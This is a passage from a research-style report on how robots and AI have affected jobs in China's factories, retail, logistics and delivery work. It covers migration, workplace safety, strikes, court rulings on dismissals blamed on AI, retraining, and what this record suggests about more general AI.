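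The same problem affects the company accounts in logistics. If ZTO's sorting lines help it take parcels from a smaller network, ZTO's workforce can grow while the industry's shrinks.

Robots may also protect jobs when demand falls. China's manufacturing exports grew 30% in 2010 and shrank 7% in 2016. In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) compared 296 prefectures, which usually consist of a city and its surrounding counties. They used customs records of robots imported by 2010, which are closer to a local count than an estimate from old job shares. For an average export shock, employment held up better by 0.16 percentage points in a prefecture with many robots (the 75th percentile) than in one with few (the 25th). Companies in prefectures with more robots sold more within China and hired more college-educated managers.

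Ma and colleagues conclude that higher productivity outweighed displacement. Their own model doesn't quite support that step. In simplified form, it gives the jobs a company loses for each unit of lost demand as:

(1 − a) × p^(−ε)

Here, a is the share of tasks that robots do, p is the company's price relative to its industry, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. More robots raise a, which makes the loss smaller, because an automated factory has fewer workers to lose. Lower prices make the loss larger, because more output depends on the same market. A small loss could therefore mean that robots had already displaced workers. The researchers partly address this by letting places with many robots and places with few follow different paths each year, and the result holds. The rise in domestic sales supports their view better than the model does.

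Other regional studies find no loss of jobs. *国内外工业机器人应用对制造业就业的影响分析* (Lin and Li, 2023) found that Chinese robots raised local manufacturing employment. *Are Robots Really Replacing Migrant Workers?* (Qi, Zhang and Xu) found higher employment among rural migrants between 2013 and 2018. *Robots and Informal Employment* (Chen, Zhao and Zhao, 2022) used the same household survey as Giuntella and colleagues, but for 2014 to 2018, and found no significant effect on whether people had a job.

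The sample probably explains some of this. Everyone in Giuntella and colleagues' sample had a job in 2010, so the study measures losses among existing workers well but misses jobs that went to people who started work later. It is good evidence that robots hurt many existing workers, but it is much less certain whether robots reduced the total number of jobs in Chinese cities.

### Migrants who go elsewhere

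A city can also lose jobs without a rise in unemployment if fewer people move there. Bian and Zhou (2024), in *The effects of robots on internal migration*, found that robots reduced the number of migrants arriving in a city but had little effect on the number leaving. The fall was mostly among young, less educated factory workers. It was larger where migrants faced longer distances, higher living costs or stricter rules under hukou, the household registration system that limits their access to local services. Zuo, Zhao and Yu, in *Industrial robot applications and individual migration decision*, also found that robots made migrants less likely to choose a city.

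The employment rate can hide job losses when migrants stay away. Suppose that without robots a city would have a million workers, 900,000 of them employed. If robots remove 50,000 jobs and 50,000 migrants stay away, the employment rate falls only from 90% to 89.5%, although the city has 5.6% fewer jobs.

Some of those migrants may have found work closer to home. Liu and Wang (2025), in *机器人应用对就业转移的影响*, found that robots in a worker's home area drew people back from other provinces, especially those with low or medium skills. Robots could create factory jobs inland while reducing migration to the coast. However, Giuntella and colleagues found no significant effect on migration among the workers they followed. People who already had jobs in a city may be less mobile than those still deciding where to go.

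Migration matters for delivery because parcel companies and food-delivery platforms recruit many of the same young rural migrants that factories do. None of these studies shows how many of the migrants who avoided a factory city became couriers elsewhere.

### Accidents and health

Factory robots seem to have made some dangerous jobs safer. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Robots as Guardians*, estimate that one more robot per thousand workers meant about 0.25 fewer serious accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths a year per thousand residents. Local officials have reasons to hide accidents, so the researchers also used a household health survey and internet searches about injury compensation, which gave consistent results. Nearly all of the improvement came from existing occupations becoming safer, not from people moving to safer work or losing their jobs.

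The size of the effect is harder to believe. Luo and colleagues attribute over 70% of the fall in workplace deaths between 2013 and 2019 to robots. If their death rates applied to all 1.4 billion people in China, that would be about 22,000 fewer deaths a year. China added about 629,000 robots over the period, so every 28 robots would have to prevent one death a year. Mines, building sites and roads are among the most dangerous workplaces but have few industrial robots. Their article, *Robots as guardians* (2025), reports that the findings hold up under an instrumental-variable analysis and other checks, so robots may well have reduced workplace deaths, even if the estimated size is wrong.

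*Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) found that robots worsened the physical and mental health of manufacturing workers, particularly those in medium-skill jobs. This is consistent with fewer accidents if robots take over dangerous work, such as operating a press, while the people around them work longer hours and worry about their jobs.

Delivery has less to gain from this kind of safety because a rider's main danger is traffic, and riders who use dispatch software are still on the road. Driverless vans could remove some of that risk for couriers, but they also add new vehicles to the street.

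### From the factory to the scooter

Delivery work is an obvious option for displaced factory workers because it takes little training and pays quickly. Former factory workers were the largest group among Meituan's new riders during the pandemic, but the pandemic also disrupted factories, so this does not show that robots had replaced them.

Chen, Zhao and Zhao provide the closest evidence of a link. They define informal work as work without both a labour contract and an employee pension or medical insurance, a definition that fits many riders' jobs. One more robot per 10,000 workers raised the chance that an employed person worked informally by 0.9 percentage points. Average robot density in the cities they studied rose from 1.14 to 4.54 per 10,000 workers between 2013 and 2017, which would imply an increase of about 3 percentage points in that chance.

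The effect was stronger for people whose previous occupation was easier to automate, as one would expect if robots displaced them. Among people without a college education, robots reduced the chance of holding a formal job at a larger company and raised the chance of running a very small business. Accounting for the size of each city's digital economy hardly changed the overall result, so the growth of platforms does not explain it.

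Informal workers also include market traders, builders and people in small workshops. Chen, Zhao and Zhao found no significant movement towards industries where informal work is more common, which counts against a large flow of workers from factories to delivery. Much of the change may therefore have happened within industries, for example when someone left a large factory to work without a contract in a small one.

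In *How Do Industrial Robots Reshape China's Employment Structure?*, Dong, Pan and Chi (2022) tested directly whether robots move workers between sectors. Manufacturing's share of combined manufacturing and service employment fell by 3.02 percentage points between 2013 and 2017, and they attribute 12.56% of that fall, or about 0.4 points, to robots. Yet they found that robots did not significantly increase either the number of factory workers moving into services or unemployment among factory workers.

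The shift came from other people. Robots made those who had just left education more likely to choose services over manufacturing, and drew workers into services from other industries. Some employers also switched from manufacturing to services and kept their staff. A 20-year-old who would once have joined an assembly line may therefore become a delivery rider without ever losing a job to a robot, and a survey that asks riders only about their last job would miss this effect.

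*工业机器人应用引致了中国劳动技能结构两极化吗？* (Wei, Gu and Ji, 2025) found that about 79.4% of workers who left routine industrial jobs for other work went to industries where the average job takes less time to learn. Delivery riding would fit that description, but the figure includes people who left for reasons unrelated to robots. By contrast, *工业机器人与中国生产工人职业流动* (Wei and Gu, 2024) found that robots made production workers change occupation more often, mostly to work that complements the machines.

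Together these studies make it plausible that some workers, especially young people, move from factories to platform work, but they do not identify or count delivery riders. If many do move, more people would compete for the same orders, which could lower piece rates in delivery even in a city where no delivery company has automated.

### What the factory results mean for shops and delivery

The 7% fall in employment can't be applied to warehouses. The robot data divide manufacturing into 13 industries but group most services together, with no separate category for shops, warehouses or parcel companies. Sorting lines and dispatch software also aren't industrial robots. A city's exposure to robots is therefore almost useless for judging how far its logistics companies have automated.

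Demand also differed. Exports were weakening during the years the factory studies cover, while parcel volume was growing by around 50% a year, so parcel companies could much more easily automate and still hire. Now that parcel growth has slowed to a few percent, the factory findings may be a better guide to logistics than they were in 2015.

The findings about who loses may apply more easily to retail and logistics. Older and less educated workers suffered most in the factories, and a 50-year-old sorter or cashier has similar difficulty retraining. Factory workers also worked longer hours at lower hourly pay. Delivery riders report something similar, though they are paid by the order and face different pressures.

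AI may change the type of contract shops offer. Liu, Zhang and Tian, in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, analysed online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024 and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's exposure to AI increased the share of flexible positions in its hiring by 1.13 percentage points. In their view, AI makes some tasks simpler and more standard, so companies can give them to flexible workers instead of full-time staff. Sun Art's small supermarkets already rely heavily on flexible staff, but the company does not attribute this to AI.

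China's smart-logistics policies, which promote automated warehouses, sorting equipment and shared freight data, could offer a more direct test, because researchers could compare places that received support early with similar places that received it later. But the evaluations published so far tend to measure carbon emissions, innovation or share prices, which don't show how jobs changed. Emissions fall when trucks run fuller, whether or not the company needs fewer sorters, and a share price can rise because a company expects to employ more people or because it expects to employ fewer. The Chinese-language studies of jobs described here concern factory robots or AI in general, not logistics policy.

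A household survey would be too small to fill the gap. If sorters and couriers make up 2% of a city's workers and automation removes a tenth of their jobs, city employment falls by 0.2%. Giuntella and colleagues had an average of about 56 people per city, so the expected loss would be roughly a tenth of one person in each city's sample. A useful study would need records from the hubs showing when each sorting line opened and the hours of everyone who worked there, including agency workers.

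## Protests, court rulings and retraining

Some Chinese workers have gone on strike over lost jobs or pay, and a few have won compensation after an employer replaced them with AI. Companies have promised retraining, and the government says it wants both rapid automation and stable employment. But couriers and riders have mostly protested over pay and treatment, and the court victories do little for workers without an employment contract.

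### Robots and strikes

Giuntella and Wang (2019) report in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* that protests became more common in provinces where robot exposure rose faster. The Chinese government publishes no strike statistics, so they used the Strike Map of China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group in Hong Kong. The group's staff searched Chinese social media daily for reports of strikes and protests, and recorded about 8,000 between 2011 and 2016.

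The study compares 31 provinces over those six years, which gives 186 observations. The table shows how many standard deviations protests per million workers rose when robot exposure rose by one standard deviation. Parentheses mark results that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Cause of protest | All sectors | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (0.29) | 0.54 |
| Pay | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Layoffs | 0.67 | 0.85 |

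The overall result is weak because its 95% confidence interval, about −0.05 to 0.63, includes zero. The pattern across causes and sectors is more persuasive. Robots should affect factory layoffs most, and construction, which uses few robots, showed no significant effect.

However, the "layoffs" category also includes protests over business closures and relocations, so a protest over a factory's move to Vietnam would count even if the factory had never used robots. Giuntella and Wang checked whether companies moving production abroad could explain their results for jobs and wages, but they report no such check for strikes.

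The Strike Map also counts only protests that someone posted about and its staff found. It lists 184 incidents for 2011 and 2,664 for 2016, and better monitoring could account for part of that increase. Giuntella and Wang's method corrects for improvements in monitoring that were the same everywhere. But if monitoring improved fastest in the coastal provinces that also bought the most robots, their results would exaggerate the effect of robots. They call the protest measure noisy and imperfect.

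Later versions of the study omit the finding. The abstract of the 2022 working paper covers training, retirement, debt and family life but not strikes, and Giuntella and colleagues' published article has no strike analysis. They may simply have narrowed the subject, since the published article follows individual workers and also omits the earlier comparison of migration between provinces. Still, the evidence linking robots to strikes comes from one early paper, which used imperfect data and concerns factory robots.

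### Why couriers and riders stop work

The strike that suspended service at one of ZTO's franchisees shows that couriers have some power over a local outlet. When they stop work, parcels pile up within a day, and replacements don't know the buildings or the customers. Unpaid wages are a common grievance in a franchise network because an outlet that loses a price war may have no money left to pay its couriers.

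Some disputes involving delivery riders have been over pay, and others over respect. In early 2021 Ele.me apologised after riders complained that it had made a Lunar New Year bonus too hard to earn. In April 2023 Meituan riders in Shanwei, Guangdong province, went on strike over pay per order. In August 2024 riders gathered at a Hangzhou office and residential complex after a rider knelt before a security guard who had stopped him.

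Chinese law allows only unions that belong to the official federation, and the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. Workers can still stop work together, but organising beyond one workplace is dangerous. Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider who ran large online chat groups, was detained within weeks of publicising the complaints about Ele.me's bonus and held for most of 2021.

A small stoppage needs much less organisation. Suppose a delivery station has 40 riders who carry 1,200 orders a day, 400 of them at lunchtime. Twenty riders log off at noon, and the rest can manage only 300 orders, leaving 100 undelivered. If the strikers want another 0.3 yuan per order, agreeing would cost the station 360 yuan a day. Paying outside riders a 5-yuan bonus to take the 100 orders would cost 500 yuan for one lunch. The station therefore has a reason to settle quickly, and a striker who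 loses 40 yuan at lunch would earn it back in four or five days at the higher rate.

These numbers are invented, and a real platform has other options. Its software can offer the strikers' orders to freelancers within seconds, which would have been much harder for a human dispatcher. The technology that creates grievances over deadlines may therefore also make strikes easier to break. Strikes are likely to work best when few spare riders are available or the weather is bad.

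Protest counts are a poor guide to how often these disputes happen. They can miss twenty riders who protest by switching off their phones, because there is no crowd to film, whereas a gathering outside a company's office may appear online within minutes. A simple count also gives a dispute among ten couriers the same weight as a strike by a thousand. China Labour Bulletin closed in June 2025, so its data can't show whether driverless vans have led to more protests since then.

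Sorting machines could have displaced workers even if nobody protested against them. Couriers who strike over pay or penalties have leverage because their outlet loses money until they return, but sorters already replaced by machines have little labour to withhold. Logistics firms also tend to cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled and hiring fewer agency workers, so there may be no group of dismissed workers to organise.

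### From strikes to lawsuits

Workers can also take a dispute to arbitration and then to court. Tang, Xiao and Luo (2024), in *Do robots sharpen labour lawsuits in developing countries?*, counted published labour cases in 286 Chinese cities from 2007 to 2019. A one-unit rise in robot exposure, which is large given that the average city's exposure was 0.63, went with about 4.4% more lawsuits. Claims over pay and over social insurance increased by similar amounts, which is consistent with some employers cutting wages or no longer paying contributions.

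When the researchers used American robot adoption to isolate the effect, their estimate rose to about 16%, with a margin of error from 1% to 33%. The court records are also incomplete. The national database of judgments opened only in 2013, and some courts have published more of their cases than others, which can make their cities appear to have more disputes.

The link between robots and lawsuits was weaker in places with more lawyers and union members. Tang and colleagues conclude that both protect workers by making it more costly for companies to break contracts. Alternatively, official unions may settle more disputes before they reach court. The link was also weaker in cities with more Confucian temples per person, which the researchers attribute to ethical management. These comparisons may equally reflect other differences between regions.

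### Dismissals blamed on AI

The best-known recent case involved a man named Zhou, who joined a Hangzhou technology company in November 2022 to check the output of AI language models for 25,000 yuan a month. The models later took over his work, and the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

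Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration. The company sued, lost in a district court, appealed, and lost again at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026. China Daily reports that the court ordered the company to pay over 260,000 yuan. This was presumably on top of the original offer.

The case depended on a clause of the Labor Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The court held that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change, which is typically something like a merger or relocation. It also found that other work at a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) quotes the court as noting that the company had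 not cited downsizing or operating difficulties.

A Beijing arbitration panel had explained the principle in more detail in a case published in December 2025. A company had switched to automated map-data collection in early 2024, closed a department, and dismissed a long-serving employee named Liu at the end of the year. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确* reports that the panel defined a "major change" as something the company could neither foresee nor resist, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces it to move. Adopting AI to stay competitive was the company's own decision, so it could not pass the risk on to Liu. A Guangzhou court had reached the same conclusion in 2024 in a case about a graphic designer, China Daily reports.

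These decisions do not ban companies from replacing people with AI. The Hangzhou court wrote that employers may upgrade their technology but must also consider workers' rights, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). An employer can still offer a comparable job, negotiate a departure, or wait for people to quit.

Article 41 of the law separately allows companies to dismiss at least 20 people, or at least a tenth of their staff, for reasons that include "major technological innovation". The company must first try to change the workers' contracts, consult the union or staff 30 days in advance, and report its plan to the labour authorities. A company that replaced 200 warehouse pickers might meet these conditions more easily than the one that dismissed only Zhou.

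The rulings also mostly make dismissal more expensive. Normal severance is one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. A courier who earns 8,000 yuan a month and has worked for five years would get 40,000 yuan in normal severance, or 80,000 if the dismissal was unlawful. The extra 40,000 yuan equals about three and a half months of what JD Logistics spends on an average operations worker. That added cost could delay automation that barely pays for itself, but would hardly stop automation that saves a full salary every year. Workers can ask to keep their job instead of taking the money, although keeping it is difficult once the job no longer exists.

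### Who can use the rulings

All three of these people had an employment contract with the company that brought in the AI. Many workers in Chinese logistics do not.

| Worker | How the company can cut the work | Likely help from the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Courier employed directly on an open-ended contract | Dismiss the courier, or wait for resignations | Strong after a dismissal, none after a resignation |
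| Employee on a fixed-term contract | Let the contract expire | Weak once it has expired |
| Agency sorter | Ask the agency for fewer people | Weak, since the agency is the employer |
| Freelance rider | Send fewer orders | Usually none, since there is no job to end |

JD.com's couriers are therefore better protected than most, because the company employs them directly. A rider who is registered as a one-person business would first have to prove that an employment relationship exists, and Tu's figures show that courts rarely accept this. If he succeeded, he would still have to show that the platform had dismissed him, when he might have noticed only that he was getting fewer orders.

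This difference may influence how companies hire. If dismissing an employee becomes more expensive, a company that expects to automate in three years has a reason to use agency workers until then. The rulings could therefore protect existing employees while making secure jobs harder for newcomers to find. There is no evidence yet on whether this is happening.

The decisions may also have limited force elsewhere, because Chinese courts publish "typical cases" as guidance that courts in other provinces do not have to follow. Pak (2026) reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers were still anxious about their jobs by August 2026, citing a weak economy and pressure from national leaders to adopt AI.

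### JD.com's promise to protect jobs

JD.com's founder, Liu Qiangdong, made a broader promise in an internal speech in 2026, saying the company would "do everything possible to safeguard employment for hundreds of thousands of staff". The quotation comes from The Next Web's *JD.com's founder vows to protect 900,000 jobs from AI*, which relies on a Bloomberg report about a video of the speech. The 900,000 figure is the whole workforce, while Liu's June forecast referred only to the 700,000 frontline workers.

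The promise sets no minimum headcount or end date, and it leaves open whether workers would keep the same pay or a job in the same city. JD Logistics' workforce fell by about 45,000 in the first half of 2026, probably because it needed fewer full-time riders. Even that drop would not clearly break the promise if the workers left voluntarily. The Next Web points out that a large Chinese employer could hardly say anything else in the current political climate.

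In October 2025, however, JD.com announced that it would buy three million robots, one million autonomous vehicles and 100,000 drones over five years, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *JD.com founder says robots could replace all 700,000 delivery workers* (2026). Liu has said that people might one day need to work only an hour a week, and that governments should tax technology monopolies at 90% to pay for it.

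### Can couriers become robot technicians?

Under its retraining programme, the Nirvana Plan, JD.com is working with 120 schools to teach frontline workers to maintain robots. Canadian HR Reporter cites a target of 10,000 workers in three years, about 2% of a blue-collar workforce of 500,000. That is roughly 28 people per school per year, and at that pace it would take 150 years to retrain all 500,000.

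A larger programme would face a shortage of jobs. If JD.com bought everything in its plan, it would have 4.1 million machines to maintain. The number of technicians needed depends on how many machines each person can maintain, and the ratios below are guesses.

| Machines per technician | Technicians needed | Share of 500,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,500 | 4% |
| 50 | 82,000 | 16% |
| 20 | 205,000 | 41% |

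To employ all 500,000 as technicians, JD.com would need one for every eight machines. If each cost as much as the average JD Logistics operations worker, that would add up to about 1,400 yuan per machine a month, more than half the estimated 2,600 yuan for buying, repairing and insuring a driverless van. Machines that needed so many technicians would save little labour. Four people serviced all the robots at the 2018 warehouse in Shanghai, which suggests that JD.com would need far fewer than one technician for every eight machines.

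JD.com may well buy fewer machines than it has announced. It would then need fewer technicians but would also displace fewer couriers. It could create more jobs by repairing other companies' robots, but manufacturers may service many of the machines themselves. In April 2026 it started a "Robot Ambulance" repair service in Beijing, which it plans to extend to more than 50 cities. JD.com also reports 183 types of frontline job, including AI trainers, but this figure doesn't show how many people work in each.

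There seem to be no results yet on how many trainees finish the programme, find technical work or earn more than they did as couriers. The factory studies show only that some people try to retrain. Giuntella and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised course-taking by 1.4 percentage points in the middle age group, up to 44, but not among older workers. The courses included foreign languages, accounting and driving, and the study did not test whether they led to better jobs.

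Age could be a serious obstacle for JD.com too. A 50-year-old courier who left school early may find the technician course harder than a 25-year-old who likes machines, and has fewer working years left in which to benefit. If the company picks the most promising applicants first, good early results would overstate what the programme could do for everyone else. A fair test would assign places to qualified applicants by lottery, then compare the pay of winners and losers two or three years later.

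### What the government is doing

China's government is encouraging automation while trying to limit the damage to employment. In its 2026 work report, it called for better measures to promote jobs and new businesses in response to AI. In January the labour ministry said it would issue guidance on AI's effects on employment. Meanwhile, the latest five-year plan puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy. The Hangzhou municipal government cites an expectation that AI agents and smart devices will reach over 90% penetration by 2030.

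China's cabinet, the State Council, said in May 2026 that it was working on comprehensive AI legislation (Zhang 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases*). The growing number of AI-related court cases involve copyright and privacy as well as employment, so the law may not settle when a company can replace its staff.

Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, thinks some displacement may be inevitable and wants companies to offer reasonable transfers and adequate compensation. Making employers pay helps someone like Zhou, but it does much less for a freelance rider, who has no employer to pay severance and usually no unemployment insurance.

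For platform workers, the government has focused on the terms of their work. The Next Web reports that new protections cover more than 200 million people and that binding rules on algorithm transparency take effect in 2027. Those rules could help riders challenge unfair penalties or deadlines, but would not entitle them to orders that go to driverless vans instead.

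## How far the record carries over to more general AI

Chinese retailers and logistics companies automated for a decade while employment in trade and transport kept growing. Economists disagree about whether this is a good guide to the effects of more general AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of work instead of one task such as assigning orders to riders.

### The two readings

The mild reading is that AI could change office work the way automation changed logistics. Machines took over one logistics task at a time, cheaper and faster delivery probably increased the number of parcels, and people kept doing the remaining tasks, such as carrying parcels upstairs. Similarly, an accountant could spend less time entering receipts and more time advising clients. In *AI skills required for 4 out of 10 graduate jobs in China* (2026), Ma cites University of Hong Kong professors who argue that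 "messy jobs", which combine many tasks, are harder to automate. Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But ‘Job Disappearance’ Is False Proposition* (2026) cites a ShanghaiTech University report that also describes AI as reorganising tasks, not making jobs disappear.

The economist Daron Acemoglu also expects a modest effect, but because AI may not raise productivity much. In 2025 he estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, or output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate predates the large advances of 2026.

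A more pessimistic reading is that the record depended on the boom in parcels, and few industries ever grow that fast. Delivery also took in people who had lost other jobs, but general AI might automate delivery and those other jobs at the same time.

Cai Fang, one of China's leading labour economists, is close to this position. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024), Cai argued that AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace almost every occupation and is improving very quickly. Displaced workers may end up in less productive, lower-paid jobs, and occupations with strong demand cannot expand without limit.

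In a June 2026 article, translated in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, Cai also argued that a company profits at once when it replaces a worker, while the benefits of creating a job come later and go largely to society. Cai still thinks job creation could outpace job losses in the long run, but only if the government changes those incentives.

Eswar Prasad of Cornell University expects AI to raise productivity but severely disrupt Chinese employment, according to Fortune (2026). *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that several Chinese economists fear a vicious circle in which people who lose jobs or income spend less, and companies facing weak demand cut costs by replacing more workers. That would undermine the mild reading, which depends on customers buying more.

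### Logistics automation outside China

Companies outside China have also automated and still hired more people. Yilmaz and Peukert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 9,300 automation projects at a multinational logistics company from 2019 to 2021. The projects involved service robots and software based on machine learning. Labour costs rose afterwards because the company needed more labour. It also relied more on temporary workers, while managers' hours fell.

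A busy site might automate and hire at the same time, so Yilmaz and Peukert used the pandemic's supply-chain disruptions and travel restrictions and an American import ban on some technology, all of which were outside the company's control. These events presumably delayed some projects for reasons unrelated to how busy a site was. But the pandemic also changed the demand for logistics, which could affect hiring regardless of automation.

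The results resemble what happened in China, where dispatch software took over work from supervisors while the number of riders rose, and where parcel hubs depend on agency workers. But online shopping was booming in many countries in those years, and one company can grow at its competitors' expense. The study therefore shares the Chinese record's main limitation, that it comes from a period of strong demand.

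Units that used only software gained half as much revenue and profit. Most companies buy general AI as software, so it may also bring in less extra business, which matters if extra business is what keeps people employed. Yilmaz and Peukert made this comparison for revenue and profit, however, so it does not show whether those units also hired fewer people.

### Robots need buildings, software needs a subscription

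At the pace of early 2026, JD Logistics would need almost 90 years to install its LangzuTech robots in all its warehouses. If the number of automated sites instead kept growing by half every six months, it would take about five years. Either way, the company has to buy robots and install them at each site.

Companies can adopt office AI without constructing new buildings. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most AI spending goes on subscriptions, services and training. The median company with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, less than the price of one driverless van. An improved model can also reach every subscriber within days, whereas a warehouse has to buy an improved robot to benefit from it.

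Changing how people work still takes time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their companies used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the American survey, companies that had not invested in AI often blamed untrained staff, privacy concerns or immature technology. The technology is maturing quickly, but the lack of training and the privacy concerns may last for years.

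### From single tasks to whole projects

The mild reading assumes that AI will keep taking over one task at a time. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), where the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

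A simple calculation shows why this rise matters. Suppose a company gives every project to the agent first, a person spends a tenth of the normal working time checking the result, and someone redoes every failed project from scratch. The labour per project, as a share of what it was before, is:

0.10 + share of projects that fail

At a 2.5% success rate this gives 0.10 + 0.975 = 1.075, so using the agent would waste labour. At 41.3% it gives 0.10 + 0.587 = 0.687, which saves 31% of the labour. An agent can therefore improve for some time with almost no effect on jobs and then start to save a lot of labour within a year.

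Freelance projects are easier to hand over to AI than jobs are, because the client has already written the instructions and collected the files. An employee often has to work out what the problem is and whom to ask about it.

Some companies were replacing freelancers with AI even before these advances. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from thousands of businesses that use Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. More than half of the businesses that paid freelancers through online marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on those marketplaces three years later. Across all the businesses, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

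To separate AI from other causes, Stevens compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with those that had used them little. Among the heaviest users, AI spending rose by about 3 cents for each dollar cut from freelance spending. (Stevens also estimates that freelancers' share of total spending fell by 15 percentage points while AI's share rose by 0.8 points, which implies about 5 cents.) Among the next-heaviest users, AI spending rose by 30 cents for each dollar cut.

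Not all of the difference is a saving on the same work. Companies may have given some of the work to employees, stopped doing it, or used AI from Google or Microsoft, which Stevens could not track. The heaviest users had also spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the fall in spending may be a return to normal. Stevens does not claim that AI reduces total employment. Freelancers may be among the first to lose work, like agency workers in logistics.

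### AI and hiring in China

The most detailed Chinese evidence comes from *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 752.6 million job advertisements posted on five recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. The paper scores tasks from 0 to 1 for how far a language model could speed them up or take them over. Food-delivery riders' tasks average about 0.15, accountants' 0.49 and Java programmers' 0.64.

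Occupations with higher scores lost ground between late 2023 and early 2026. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

change in ln(share of advertisements) = a − 1.33 × exposure

The gap in exposure between Java programmers and delivery riders is 0.49, and e^(−1.33 × 0.49) is about 0.52, so an occupation as exposed as Java programming would have lost nearly half its share of advertisements relative to one as exposed as delivery riding. This is an average, and individual occupations vary widely around it.

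Employers mostly advertised fewer jobs in the exposed occupations, and did not systematically remove the exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertised. This fits poorly with the mild reading, in which jobs survive with a different mix of tasks. However, the exposed tasks declined more slowly than the occupations, because they also appear in jobs that are not shrinking.

The ShanghaiTech report appears to use the same database, since both have 65,200 entries and 1,267 occupations. Its milder conclusion therefore probably comes from emphasizing the tasks that continue instead of the occupations that shrink, not from independent evidence.

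Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an economic slowdown could produce the same pattern as AI. The shift away from work exposed to AI remains when they leave out property, construction and software, so a slump in those industries is a less likely explanation. But an advertisement doesn't always lead to a hire, and one vacancy can be advertised several times.

Other Chinese sources show the same pattern and have the same weakness. A report by Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin found that job advertisements fell more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations exposed to AI, according to Li (2025). PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) finds 16% more advertisements in 2025 than in 2018 in the least exposed quarter of occupations, and 47% fewer in the most exposed quarter. The comparison starts four years before ChatGPT's release, so AI chatbots cannot explain all of the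 difference.

Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks companies are freezing entry-level hiring instead of dismissing staff, according to Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026). She thinks overall employment remains stable and many people who lose jobs find new ones quickly. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, rose from 14.9% in May 2025 to 15.6% in May 2026. A hiring freeze would contribute to that rise, but so would a weak economy or a larger graduating class.

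American researchers face the same problem. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the job search also became harder for graduates who went into highly paid jobs, which suggests that the job market for young workers had weakened more generally.

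The recruitment site Maimai reported that nearly four in ten advertisements for new graduates were related to AI in early 2026, up from nearly three in ten a year before. This share can rise even as jobs disappear. For example, if total advertisements fell from 100 to 70 and AI-related ones fell from 30 to 28, the share would rise from 30% to 40%. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes a study of vacancies from 2010 to 2018 in which companies exposed to AI hired more AI specialists but fewer people overall.

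*AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) found slightly higher wages in Chinese cities where employers advertised more AI jobs. Average wages exclude people who were never hired, so the finding is compatible with a freeze on entry-level hiring.

### What executives report

Company surveys are the strongest evidence so far for the mild reading. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The results were similar two years earlier.

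Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues predicted that AI would reduce American employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. Large companies expected cuts, while smaller ones expected to add a few people. The executives also expected routine clerical work's share of total employment to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, partly offset by growth in skilled technical jobs.

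In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. For the next three, they predicted a 1.4% rise in productivity, a 0.8% rise in output and a 0.7% fall in employment. Their forecast fits the harsher reading, in which labour per unit of output falls faster than output grows, though the predicted changes are small. Employees in the same survey expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

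These surveys are good evidence about the recent past, but executives answered them around the end of 2025, when the best agents still failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Executives can also count dismissals more easily than the people their companies would otherwise have hired.

### Can delivery still take people in?

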